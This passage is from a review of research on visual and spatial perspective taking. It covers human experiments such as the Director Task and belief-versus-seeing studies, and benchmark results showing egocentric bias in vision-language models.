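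The researchers had matched the groups for verbal ability, so the autistic children were about eight years old on average and the typical children about four. Their age may explain why the autistic children did better at mental rotation, but it can't explain why they did worse at taking the doll's view. General trouble with spatial tasks can't explain that either, so this study supports a link between Level 2 visual perspective taking and social reasoning.

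A later study suggests that autistic children can reach the same answers using a different process. Samuel, Cole and Eacott report that Pearson and colleagues (2016) found autistic and typical children equally accurate at judging how a figure looked from other angles. The autistic children's scores were related to how well they did at mental rotation, while the typical children's were related to how well they matched body positions. If this is right, equal accuracy in the earlier studies doesn't show that the groups used the same process, and a difference in accuracy may depend on how well the task suits mental rotation.

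### Brain imaging

Much of the brain research concerns the temporo-parietal junction, the area on each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The right junction responds more strongly when people read about someone's thoughts than about their appearance or bodily sensations, so some researchers think it is specialised for beliefs. The left junction seems to have a more general role. Perner and colleagues found that it was as active for stories about a signpost pointing the wrong way as for stories about a person with a false belief, even though a signpost has no mind and its direction merely conflicts with what the reader knows.

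Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether perspective taking uses this left-sided area. Aichhorn and colleagues asked people whether one object was in front of another from an avatar's viewpoint, and found activity in an area that earlier studies of theory of mind had identified. David and colleagues asked people whether the left or right object was higher from the avatar's viewpoint, compared this with judging which object the avatar preferred, and found completely separate networks for the two tasks.

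Schurz and colleagues pooled 14 imaging studies of perspective taking (216 people) and 25 of false belief (419 people). Brain activity in the two kinds of task overlapped in the upper part of the left temporo-parietal junction but not the right. It also overlapped in the precuneus, which is active in mental imagery, and near an area of the left visual cortex that responds to bodies. They suggest that the left temporo-parietal junction represents differences in perspective of any kind.

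The overlap is fairly coarse evidence that perspective taking and reasoning about beliefs have something in common. The method reconstructs activity from published peaks and blurs each one over about 20 millimetres, so neighbouring areas can look like one. However, *Investigating the Neural and Behavioral Association of Spatial, Cognitive, and Affective Perspective Taking* (2022), a doctoral dissertation from Temple University, reports a second pooled analysis that found no area common to taking another's viewpoint, understanding beliefs and understanding feelings. Beliefs and feelings shared several areas, while taking a viewpoint shared areas with switching attention. This doesn't strictly contradict Schurz and colleagues, who did not require an area to be active for feelings as well.

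We can't tell from these pooled analyses whether the brain treats visual and spatial judgements differently. Schurz and colleagues combined Level 1 with Level 2 to include more people, and in some of their "visual" studies participants made spatial judgements about left and right or in front and behind. *Distinct Neural Dynamics of Spatial Transformations* reports different brain activity for imagining oneself elsewhere and imagining objects turning, but this is not the distinction between visual and spatial judgements.

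Overlap is also hard to interpret as evidence for a social process. Ward and colleagues point out that perspective taking is related to navigation skills, and suggest that it may have developed from a basic ability to work out where to go to see or reach something. Other people would then serve as landmarks that prompt us to imagine a particular place. If so, people might use the same process to work out a partner's view and their own view from an empty chair, and need something more to judge what the partner believes.

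### Perspective taking without sight

Someone blind from birth can still know that a cup is on another person's left, so blindness could in principle separate spatial from visual perspective taking. But the existing evidence is mostly about which perspective people prefer. In one method, a device on the stomach vibrates in the shape of b, d, p or q, which are the same shape in different orientations. The letter people report depends on whether they read the shape as if from their own position or from that of someone facing them.

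In their 2024 summary of the results, Samuel, Erle and colleagues report that about 80% of people spontaneously read such letters from their own perspective and 20% from outside it. People with visual impairments are more likely to use their own perspective, while people with hearing impairments are more likely to read from outside it.

The touch task shows that people can adopt different viewpoints on something they can't see. The result for people with visual impairments could mean that sight helps people learn to adopt a viewpoint outside their own bodies, or that people who rely on touch have more reason to keep their bodies as the reference. It doesn't show that people with visual impairments couldn't find another person's left if asked.

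### Nine processes

In a 2024 paper, Samuel, Erle, Surtees, Apperly and six colleagues agreed that there is no single way to solve every perspective-taking problem, and listed nine processes that people may use.

| Process | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Embodiment | imagining one's own body turning into the other's position |
| Directional cues | using the direction of a gaze, a body or an object |
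| Geometrical computation | calculating with angles, as in φ′ = φ − θ |
| Line-of-sight drawing | checking whether anything blocks the line from the other's eyes |
| Minimal registration | linking a person with an object and its properties, without representing how it looks to them |
| Object rotation | picturing the object turning until it shows the other's view |
| Propositional representation | holding a statement in mind, such as "she sees a 9" |
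| Rule-based reasoning | applying a rule, such as "a 6 upside down is a 9" |
| Simulating perception | forming something like a visual experience of the other's view |

Some of these nine processes could work together, so they are not competing explanations. A person could conclude "she sees a 9" by imagining themselves in her seat, mentally rotating the numeral or applying a rule. Samuel and colleagues hope to tell the processes apart by what each can represent and how much effort it takes. For example, drawing a line of sight can show that someone sees a numeral, but not whether it looks like a 6 or a 9 to them.

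Given the list, it seems doubtful that the capacities can simply be counted. The posture experiments suggest that people can use embodiment to judge both how a numeral looks and where a cup lies, but people can also judge the numeral by a rule, without imagining any movement. Samuel and colleagues doubt that any one process is essential to Level 2. They suggest that its tasks may be related only by "family resemblance", where each task shares some processes with others but no process is common to all of them. Alternatively, the tasks may fall into separate clusters, which would replace Level 2 as a category.

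They also warn that research may show the grouping of visual with spatial perspective taking to be "theoretically unwarranted", although Surtees and Apperly's own experiments are the main evidence that content matters less than level. Samuel and colleagues recommend examining how scores on different tasks vary together across people, an approach that has helped researchers study executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and actions. This was not possible for content in the 2013 experiments, because each participant made only visual or only spatial judgements.

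## From what others see to what they know, mean and intend

Suppose you are baking with a partner who stands across the counter, facing you. A small, a medium and a large bowl sit between you, and a cereal box hides the small one from your partner. They say, "Pass me the small bowl." To respond well, you have to work out what your partner sees, what they know, which bowl they mean and what they intend to do with it, and getting one of these right doesn't guarantee that you will get the next one right.

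| What you judge correctly | How you can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| **Seeing:** your partner can't see the small bowl | You conclude that they don't know about it, but they put it there before you set down the box |
| **Knowing:** they know about all three bowls | You conclude that they mean the smallest of the three, but they are choosing between the two you can both see |
| **Meaning:** they mean the medium bowl | You fill it with flour, but they wanted to wash it |

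People know about many things they can't currently see, because they remember them or someone has told them. Their knowledge can also be out of date, like the boy's in the false-belief test, so you need to keep track of what they saw and when.

Butterfill and Apperly argue in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* that someone can track, within limits, what others perceive, know and believe without representing beliefs as such.

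What someone knows doesn't determine what their words refer to either. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions for a task in which a speaker can't see one of several blocks. To remove the ambiguity, they stated both that the speaker doesn't know about the hidden block and that the speaker's words refer only to blocks the speaker can see.

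You can also reason in the opposite direction. If your partner asks for "the small bowl with the chipped rim", you learn that they know about a bowl they can't see.

### The Director Task

Psychologists have mostly studied the step from seeing to meaning with the Director Task. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated two people, a listener and a director, on opposite sides of an upright four-by-four grid of slots that held everyday objects. The listener could see every object, but covers hid some slots from the director. The director, who was secretly working for the researchers, followed a script to tell the listener which objects to move.

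In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles, the smallest of which was hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see. In another, he asked for "the bottom block" when the lowest of three blocks was hidden from him. For comparison, the researchers sometimes replaced the hidden object with one that didn't fit the request, such as a toy monkey in place of the candle. They also tracked the listeners' eyes.

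| | Experiment 1 (20 listeners) | Experiment 2 (40 listeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Listener reached for the hidden object when the words fitted it | 23% of trials | 20% of trials |
| Listener actually took hold of it | 17% | 15% |
| Average time looking at it when the words fitted it | 420 ms | 452 ms |
| Average time looking at it when they did not | 178 ms | 106 ms |
| Median delay in settling on the right object | 700 ms | 700 ms |

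Listeners almost never reached for the hidden object when the words didn't fit it. They also knew what the director could see, because they had swapped roles with him for a practice round and, in the second experiment, had put the hidden objects in place themselves. In the seconds before the critical instruction, these listeners looked mostly at objects both people could see. But once they heard the instruction, they considered the hidden ones too.

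Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes interpret words from their own view first, then use what they know about the speaker to correct themselves. They noted that the results also fit a weaker account, in which knowing what the speaker can see makes listeners less likely to consider objects hidden from the speaker but doesn't completely prevent it.

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, had listeners hide an object in a bag so that the director couldn't know what it was. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, report that listeners still tried to move the hidden object in 30% of critical cases, and that 71% of them did so at least once in four opportunities. The second figure counts a listener who made one mistake the same as one who made four.

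People keep improving at the task well after early childhood. Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010), in *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, gave a computerised version to 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. They compared it with a task that had no director, in which participants had to ignore any object on a grey background. Participants aged 14 to 17 followed this rule as well as adults did, but made more errors than adults when following the director.

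In *Development of online use of theory of mind during adolescence*, Symeonidou, Dumontheil and colleagues (2016) tested 65 people and found a similar pattern. Children and adolescents made more errors than adults when following a director, but not when following the rule. A general improvement in ignoring distractions would not easily explain this, because both tasks require participants to ignore objects they can see.

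### Attention or theory of mind

A listener can do well in the Director Task without thinking much about the director. As Rubio-Fernández (2016) points out in *The director task*, ignoring the covered slots is enough. A listener who fails to ignore them may understand the director's view but have trouble with selective attention.

Rubio-Fernández also objects that the task is artificial. People routinely talk about things they can't see, so a listener who considers a hidden object is not necessarily ignoring the speaker's mental state. This objection does not fully excuse the errors in the original studies. In the 2000 study, the director's photograph of the target arrangement had the same slots blocked out, so hidden objects were clearly not part of the game. In the 2003 study, the director couldn't know what was in the bag. But the objection may help explain why the task is hard, since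 listeners have to set aside the usually sound assumption that speakers may be talking about things they can't see.

To test whether listeners do think about the director, Rubio-Fernández recruited 21 pairs of students and let the directors choose their own words. The two students in each pair looked at grids of four squares on separate screens. The follower saw four pictures, one on a grey background, and both students were told that the director's grey square was empty. In the second half of the session, the researcher secretly moved the director's grey square, so that the director could see the picture that the follower thought was hidden.

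The director might now see an orange fish and a blue one, and ask for "the orange fish". The follower thought the director could see only the orange fish, so the mention of colour was puzzling. Sixteen of the 21 followers came to suspect the director could sometimes see the hidden picture, and all of them could give examples. They looked at the grey square less and less during the first half, then more again in the second.

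Four followers noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey square. The usual measures would count them as good perspective takers for trying not to let the hidden picture distract them, but they missed the evidence of what the director knew. This is a convincing example of how a good score can mislead, although four people are too few to show how common the strategy is. The questionnaire may also have encouraged suspicion by asking followers directly whether they had any, but that wouldn't explain how the followers who reported suspicion could point to the right trials.

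Santiesteban and colleagues had taken the attention argument further in 2015 by replacing the director with a camera. Autistic and non-autistic adults both performed similarly with the camera and with the director, and the researchers concluded that people seldom reason about minds in this task. Rubio-Fernández replies that their "director" was a still picture with recorded instructions, so, like the camera, it had no mind. The result is a good reason not to treat the computerised task as a pure test of theory of mind, but it is weaker evidence about conversations between people.

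The comparison with the grey-background rule also doesn't show whether participants think about what the director knows. Under the rule, participants already know which objects to ignore, while in the director condition they have to work it out from the director's position. Santiesteban and colleagues argued that this extra spatial work could explain the extra errors, even if no participant thinks about the director's knowledge.

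### Speakers who choose their own words

The scripted instructions may also have been misleading. In one item, the director says "the tape" and means a cassette tape, but the listener can also see a roll of tape hidden from the director, which fits the word at least as well. A real speaker who knows that some objects are hidden from them might be more specific.

Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, tested whether speakers allow for what only their partner can see. In 83 pairs of people online, the speaker typed a description of a shape in a grid so that the partner could pick it out. When curtains hid two squares from the speaker but not from the partner, speakers used 1.25 more words on average, even when the shape's name alone would have distinguished it from everything they could see. They were allowing for objects they had never seen and that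 might not exist.

The researchers then repeated the 2003 Director Task with 116 pairs. Some speakers had to send the original scripted instructions for the critical objects, while others could write their own. Listeners wrongly chose the hidden object on 51% of critical trials with the script and 20% without it. In a separate study, raters judged that the speakers' own descriptions fitted the intended object much better than the hidden one, while the scripted descriptions fitted both about equally well.

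A simple model shows why the wording matters so much. Suppose a listener weighs two interpretations of an instruction, one based on what both people can see and one based on everything the listener can see. Let w be the weight on the first, between 0 and 1, and let q be the chance that someone using only the second would choose the hidden object. Then

chance of choosing the hidden object = (1 − w)q

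If w is 0.5 and the speaker says "the tape", q might be 0.8, which gives an error rate of 40%. If the speaker says "the cassette tape", q might fall to 0.1 and the error rate to 5%. The listener gives the speaker's view the same weight in both cases, so an error rate in the Director Task depends on the speaker's words as well as the listener's perspective taking.

Hawkins and colleagues extend models of this kind by assuming that increasing w takes effort. The most a listener can gain by attending fully to the speaker's view is q, so when speakers are usually specific, listeners should put little effort into it. They should try harder once they discover that a speaker is vague. Errors fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth, but they fell across both the scripted and unscripted conditions, so general practice may explain the improvement just as well as learning about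 a particular speaker.

Hawkins and Goodman had argued in their earlier paper that the apparent failures of theory of mind were really successes, because listeners were relying on sensible expectations about speakers. This seems too generous. Their argument explains why a listener might not check what the speaker can see, but the listener still chooses an object that the speaker couldn't have meant. The lower error rate with natural speakers doesn't show that listeners took the speaker's perspective better either, since a specific description helps even someone who ignores the speaker's view. The lower rate does suggest that the scripted task exaggerates how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary conversation.

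The difficulty of the display matters too. In a pilot study with simple shapes, Hawkins and colleagues found that listeners almost never chose the hidden object, even when the speaker's words were deliberately ambiguous.

### Whose left a speaker means

Unlike "small", "left" means different things from opposite sides of the grid. You can know where your partner's left is and still not know whether they mean their left or yours, because they may have switched to your perspective to help you.

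Suppose two people face each other and one asks for "the cup on the left". Let a be the chance that the speaker uses the listener's left, and b the chance that the listener assumes the speaker's left. If they choose independently,

chance of understanding = (1 − a)b + a(1 − b)

If both partners always use their own left, a and b are 0 and they always misunderstand each other. The same happens if both always use the other's left, because a and b are then 1. They succeed every time only if one always adapts and the other never does. So besides taking the other's perspective, partners need some agreement about whose frame they are using, which they can reach by saying "my left" or by asking.

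Speakers sometimes describe a scene from someone else's perspective, as many of Tversky and Hard's respondents did when describing photographs. Loy and Demberg report that respondents did so more often when the question drew attention to the person's action, as in "where does he place the book?" But respondents were not talking to the person in the photograph, so these results are better evidence of which frames of reference come to mind than of how speakers choose one for a listener.

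Listeners vary widely in whose perspective they use. In a 2011 study by Duran and colleagues, people followed requests that could be understood from either side of a table. Most of them consistently chose one side, and they were split roughly evenly between their own and their partner's. Loy and Demberg ran a similar task with a simulated partner and analysed the choices of 159 people. About 40% mostly used their own perspective, 30% mostly used their partner's and 30% switched between them.

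Much as Kessler and Rutherford had predicted, people who switched between perspectives tended to use their partner's for "front" and "back" but varied more for "left" and "right". The link with spatial orientation ability arose because people who consistently used their partner's perspective scored better than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other.

Loy and Demberg suggest that people who find it hard to imagine another position are less willing to do it. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The requests in the task also fitted both objects, and the partner was a computer program, so no choice could be wrong. Using one's own left was therefore a preference rather than an egocentric error. People might choose differently with a human partner who was visibly waiting for a particular object.

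### When one kind of perspective taking is enough

Some requests require only visual perspective taking, some only spatial, and some neither. In the table, unless noted otherwise, the speaker faces you, says "left" to mean their own left, and knows only about objects they can see.

| Request | Visual needed? | Spatial needed? |
|---|---|---|
| "The small candle", when the smallest is hidden from them | yes | no |
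| "The potato on the left", when you can both see both potatoes | no | yes |
| "The cup on my left", from a blindfolded partner who remembers where the cups are | no | yes |
| "The leftmost jar", when some jars are hidden from them | yes | yes |
| "The red apple", when you can both see the only one | no | no |

The critical instructions described above for the Director Task belong in the first row. So does "the bottom block", because two people sitting upright agree about which way is down. A high score on such instructions therefore does not show whether a listener can find a speaker's left. Similarly, Loy and Demberg's ambiguous requests do not test whether listeners notice what a speaker can't see.

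### What a partner is about to do

People who work together also have to anticipate actions that nobody has described. Suppose you and a partner are carrying a sofa, facing each other from opposite ends. Your partner says "left" and steps to their left. If you step to your own left, the two of you will pull the sofa in opposite directions, so you have to step to your right. Working this out requires spatial perspective taking, regardless of what either of you can see over the sofa.

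Interpreting someone's reach can raise a similar problem. Two cups stand in a line between you and your partner, 30 and 60 centimetres from them. If you expect your partner to take the cup nearer to them, you have to judge distance from their position, because that cup is the one farther from you. If their hand passes it, they are probably reaching for the other cup.

When your partner could be reaching for either of two cups, knowing what they can see can help you tell which one they want. If a box hides one cup from them, the other is the more likely goal, unless they remember the hidden one. Often, though, you don't need to take their perspective. You can see that their fingers are about to close round a handle without working out what they see or which side of them the handle is on.

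You may know what your partner is reaching for but not why. They might pick up a cup to drink from it, wash it or move it out of the way. Where they look or turn next may help you tell which, but so may information unrelated to their viewpoint, such as whether the cup is dirty.

Tversky and Hard's results and the earlier studies of ambiguous numerals suggest that other people's actions encourage perspective taking. But these studies measured how people described or read a scene, not whether they predicted what the other person would do. They also do not show that taking a partner's perspective helps people work together better.

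### Seeing and believing

If someone closes their eyes, their view changes but their beliefs about the room do not. Judging how an object looks to someone could still involve the same mental process as judging what they believe about it. Green, Shaw and Kessler tested this in *Dissociating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning using a novel integrated paradigm* by comparing the two judgements in cases where they had the same answer.

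In their first experiment, each trial went as follows:

1. A woman sat at a table with her back to the participant. On the table was a toy hare or locomotive, facing one of four ways.
2. She left the room, and a bucket covered the toy.
3. The bucket came off briefly. On half the trials, the other toy replaced the first before the bucket went back.
4. The woman returned to the same chair, or to one a quarter of the way round the table.
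5. The participant read either "What will she actually see?" or "What will she expect to see?", pressed a key once they had pictured the answer, and then chose from eight pictures.

The table gives average response times for trials on which the woman's belief was true, so both questions had the same answer. Her belief was true when nobody had swapped the toy. In the third experiment, the toy was always swapped, and her belief was true when she watched it happen.

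| Experiment | Viewpoints differ by | What she will see | What she will expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (42 people) | 0° | 1,264 ms | 1,264 ms |
| 1 | 90° | 1,378 ms | 1,482 ms |
| 2 (62 people) | 0° | 1,407 ms | 1,408 ms |
| 2 | 90° | 1,586 ms | 1,703 ms |
| 3 (51 people) | 0° | 1,355 ms | 1,543 ms |
| 3 | 90° | 1,875 ms | 2,002 ms |

In the first two experiments, people took longer to judge her belief only when her viewpoint differed from theirs. When the viewpoints matched, people could answer either question from their own view. In the third experiment, people were slower overall to judge belief, and the difference did not reliably depend on the angle. In all three experiments, people took longer to judge false beliefs than true ones.

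The need to remember the first toy probably doesn't explain why people answer the belief question more slowly. Green and colleagues checked this in the second experiment by also asking participants what they themselves had seen at the start and what they would see now. Participants answered faster about the start.

Green and colleagues conclude that the two judgements are at least partly distinct, and suggest that judging beliefs requires a more complex representation of another mind. The consistent difference in response times is good evidence that the belief question requires something extra, but it doesn't show that the two judgements use separate processes. To say what the woman expects to see from a new chair, participants have to work out what she thinks is under the bucket and how it would look from there. The belief question may therefore include the whole perspective-taking task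 and add a step to it.

Green and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time may also come from uncertainty. What she sees depends only on the toy and her position, but what she expects could depend on anything she has seen, heard or guessed, so participants may need a moment to decide that only what she saw matters. The wording could also contribute, because "actually" refers directly to the toy that is there now, while "expect" requires participants to check whether she knows about it.

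## How well vision-language models judge a scene from another position

Psychologists can study perspective taking through people's response times, but researchers who test vision-language models look mainly at accuracy and at which wrong answers the models choose. Early tests were limited. In 2024, Gracjan Góral and colleagues adapted the dot-perspective task for models but asked only Level 1 questions, and Bridget Leonard and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, with about eight trials per condition. According to Prunty and colleagues' summary of Leonard's results, GPT-4o did very badly when the person in the picture didn't share the viewer's perspective, and reasoning step by step helped only when the person faced the opposite way.

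### The Rotating Figure Task

In March 2026, Prunty and colleagues published a much larger version of Leonard's test, with 27,000 questions for each model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and its o3 and o4-mini, from 2025. The two 2025 models reason at length before they answer. OpenAI has since replaced all four models.

Each picture shows a room from above, with a person in the middle and a number or letter on the floor nearby. When the person faces the top of the picture, their left and right match the viewer's and the angular disparity is 0°. When they face the bottom, it is 180°. The main questions were:

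| | Visual question | Spatial question |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Can the person see the symbol? | Is it in front of or behind the person? |
| Level 2 | What number or letter can the person see? | Is it on the person's left or right? |

A further test combined the two Level 2 judgements. Two symbols were in front of the person, and the models had to identify which one the person saw on their left or on their right.

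In a pilot, the models did poorly at identifying which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow showing the direction. Even with the arrow, o3 correctly named the colour of the wall in front of the person only 72% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 40%. In some trials the person faced a corner, so neither wall was clearly in front. Without those trials, the scores rose to 80% and 44%. Some of the models' later errors may therefore come from misjudging the person's direction. Misreading the symbols is a less likely cause, because all four models identified 82 to 91% of upright symbols.

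At Level 1, where guessing gives 50%, o4-mini came closest to being reliable. It answered 98 or 99% of visibility questions correctly when the disparity was below 45° or above 135°, but only 81 to 83% in between. The other reasoning model, o3, scored 75 to 79% whatever the angle, and some of its errors were answers in a form the question didn't allow. The human results show no dip like o4-mini's. In one of Surtees and colleagues' experiments, students made Level 1 judgements best at 60° and 120°, which fall in the range where o4-mini did worst.

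### Keeping sides and swapping them

The left-right scores are easier to interpret when compared with two simple rules, keeping one's own left and right or swapping them. As with the cup and the spoon earlier, each rule is correct half the time when the person faces a side wall. In this test, that is also true over a wide range of other angles, because the symbol always lay within a 60° cone in front of the person, slightly to one side. With the symbol 20° to the side, for example, each rule is correct on half the trials at every disparity from 20° to 160°. Keeping sides always works only close to 0°, and swapping them always works only close to 180°.

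The first three rows of the table give the accuracy each rule would produce, averaged over each range of angles. The other rows give the models' scores.

| Which side of the person is the symbol on? | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: keep own left and right | 72% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Rule: always swap | 28% | 50% | 50% | 72% |
| Rule: keep below 90°, swap above | 72% | 50% | 50% | 72% |
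| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| o3 (2025) | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 86% | 66% | 63% | 80% |

GPT-4o-mini's scores are almost exactly what we would expect if it ignored the person's direction and answered from its own view. GPT-4o's scores are similar. The scores of o3 and o4-mini drop at intermediate angles and recover when the person faces the viewer. Prunty and colleagues think these reasoning models swap left and right, or turn a 6 into a 9, when the person is opposite, but can't carry out smaller rotations.

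That explanation fits o3's results, which were no better than the mixed rule's except for a small advantage between 45° and 90°. But it doesn't fully account for o4-mini's results. Keeping or swapping sides can score at most 50% in the middle ranges, but o4-mini scored 66% and 63%. Its score below 45° is also higher than the mixed rule would give even if every symbol lay at the edge of the cone. So o4-mini must have used the person's actual direction on some trials, though not reliably.

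People are slowest at left-right judgements when the disparity is 180°, but for the reasoning models this was one of the easiest angles.

### Visual and spatial scores

For each Level 2 question about appearance, the researchers turned the symbol so that it looked upright to the person. Here are the scores for those questions and for the ones that combined appearance with left and right.

| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
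|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the person see? | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| | GPT-4o (2024) | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| | o3 (2025) | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |
| | o4-mini (2025) | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| What can they see on their left (or right)? | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 75% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| | GPT-4o (2024) | 75% | 42% | 17% | 2% |
| | o3 (2025) | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |
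| | o4-mini (2025) | 80% | 47% | 25% | 28% |

Visual and spatial scores diverge most clearly in GPT-4o. As the person turned to face the viewer, the model's accuracy on left and right fell from 78% to 19%, while its accuracy on appearance rose from 31% to 54%. It seems to have flipped the symbols without swapping left and right. The percentages for the two kinds of question aren't directly comparable, since one has two possible answers and the other has many, but guessing can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. In o3 and o4-mini, both scores are high at the start and end of the turn and low in between. The models' Level 1 scores give less reason to separate the two judgements. For o4-mini, the visual and spatial scores at this level differ by about one point at most, but in this test, as in Surtees and colleagues' pictures, whatever was in front of the person was also visible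 to them.

Two other results suggest that a gap between visual and spatial scores depends heavily on the model and the task. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell as the angle increased for both visual and spatial Level 2 questions. In the same team's version of the Director Task, o3 did much better with reversed left and right than with objects its partner couldn't see.

The low scores for appearance near 0° are odd because the symbol there is almost upright for the viewer too, so a model only has to read it. GPT-4o was correct on 31% of these trials. It scored 75% when the picture contained two symbols and it first had to pick the one on the correct side, so it could evidently read them. It may have flipped the symbols when no flipping was needed. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling models to attend to whether numbers appear as a 6 or a 9 from different angles, but they can't be the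 whole explanation, because models received the same instructions with the two-symbol questions.

When the person faced the viewer, every model did poorly on the combined questions. The best score was o3's 31%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Both GPT-4o models scored 2%, far below chance, as a model would if it consistently gave the answer that is correct from its own viewpoint.

### Cards rotated by 180°

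In a test from February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, made the wrong answers more informative. Their test, FlipSet, shows a card with a short string of digits or letters and a plush monkey on the other side of it. The model must say what the monkey sees. If the card reads 81 from the camera, the options are:

- 18, which counts as correct because it is 81 turned by 180°
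- 81, the egocentric answer
- 78, which looks similar to the correct answer
- 87, which has no particular relation to it

There are 28 such strings, each with 12 different orders of the options. The team tested 103 publicly available models with between 1 and 90 billion parameters, from families such as LLaVA, Llama and Qwen. Average accuracy was 8.96%, and the best model reached 33.9%. 91.3% of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's breakdown shows that 75.88% of all answers were egocentric, although its introduction gives this figure as a share of errors. Among errors alone, the egocentric share was about 83%.

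Scores this far below chance mean that the models weren't guessing. They usually reported what the camera saw.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models two control tasks with the same pictures. In the first, the models only had to judge whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's. In the second, they had to give the string after a 180° rotation, with no mention of anyone's view. The models averaged 90.4% on the first, 26.1% on the second and 10.3% on the full task. So most of them could tell that the monkey saw something different, but could not work out what. Models that were better at rotation also did better on the full task (r = 0.75), whereas scores for recognising a different view did not correlate with scores on the full task (r = 0.01). The second correlation is weak evidence, because most models scored close to 100% on recognising a different view.

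Wang and colleagues go further and argue that models can't combine the abilities they have. The researchers multiplied each model's two control scores to predict its score on the full task. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on recognising a different view and 50.5% on rotation, so its predicted score was about 50.5%, but it scored 33.9%. Of the 24 models, 22 scored lower than predicted.

This part of the argument is less secure. Most models could barely rotate the strings, averaging 26.1%, so they had little rotation ability to combine with anything else. Asking for a rotated string also makes it obvious that the unrotated string is wrong, so a model that can't rotate might rule that option out and guess among the rest. The question about the monkey doesn't make the tempting answer obviously wrong.

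A more basic problem is that, according to the paper, the card stands upright with its back to the monkey, so the monkey would see a blank card. If the print showed through, the monkey would see it mirrored, not turned by 180°. The test would be sound if the card lay flat on the floor between the camera and the monkey. The answer from DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat was that a "q" would look like a "p" from the other side. This is correct for a mirror image, but it was scored as wrong because a rotated "q" is a "b". Repeating the camera's view is still a mistake for most of these strings, so the evidence of egocentric bias largely still holds. The exact accuracy scores and the comparison with the rotation task are less reliable.

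One model error reported in the paper resembles a human one. OpenFlamingo-9B correctly turned each letter of "nod" but left them in their original order, which gave "uop" instead of "pou". Some of Samuel and colleagues' participants did the same, turning 69 into 96. This is a single example, though, and nobody has reported human scores on FlipSet. The test included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and many of the models tested were already old.

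### When nobody states the reference frame

The questions in these tests specify whose view to use, but everyday requests often don't. Chen and colleagues point out that most benchmarks of reference frames either name the frame or offer a list of answers, so they can't show which frame a model would use without being told. The team's own questions are open-ended, such as "Where is the plant?"

Reportedly, general models usually answer from the camera's position. In one example, a sofa faces the camera and a model is asked for the plant to the right of the sofa. A model that answers from the camera's position rules out the plant on the sofa's own right, which the speaker may have meant.

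Defaulting to the camera's viewpoint isn't a mistake in itself, and many of Loy and Demberg's listeners shared this default when a request was ambiguous. It becomes a mistake when the question specifies another frame of reference. Tests with *COMFORT* and *FoREST*, two benchmarks that specify the frame, showed this kind of weakness. In *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026), models did reasonably well in the viewer's frame but much worse in the frame of the person or object in the picture.

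Training data may be part of the reason. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the datasets used to teach spatial reasoning and finds that most show a scene from a single view and that the egocentric frame is the most common. *Allocentric Perceiver* suggests that the image itself interferes. If a bag appears on the left of the image, that strong visual cue competes with the conclusion that the bag is on a man's right. Both explanations predict that models will do best when the camera and the other person share a view, so the results above can't distinguish between the two.

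### Scores on models from 2026

In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in September 2026 while developing one of their own. The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, from June. Luna and Terra are two versions of GPT-5.6, and "medium" and "high" refer to how much the model reasons before it answers. The first three columns come from the perspective-taking part of a benchmark called OmniSpatial. The paper labels the second column "Allo", short for allocentric, but its questions use the frame of reference of a person or object in the scene. The last column comes from ViewSpatial-Bench and covers where objects lie from a person's viewpoint.

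| Model | Camera's view | Another's view | Imagined observer's view | Direction from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) | 83% | 50% | 46% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (medium) | 81% | 56% | 53% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (medium) | 80% | 43% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | 84% | 48% | 46% | 60% |

Every model scored far higher from the camera's position than from anyone else's, with gaps of 26 to 38 points between the first two columns. The columns contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from harder scenes rather than the change of view. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 6 points higher on another's view and 9 points higher on directions from a person, but 4 points lower on imagined observers.

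Scores also depend on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 77% of questions about directions from a person's position, but 56% of OmniSpatial's questions from another's view.

Xiao and colleagues give no human scores, so for a comparison with people we have to go back to *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2025), which covers eight spatial benchmarks. Cai, Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect performance gives 100. On the whole of OmniSpatial, people scored 90 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 44. On MindCube, which they classify entirely as perspective taking, people scored 92, GPT-5 scored 35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, scored 40.

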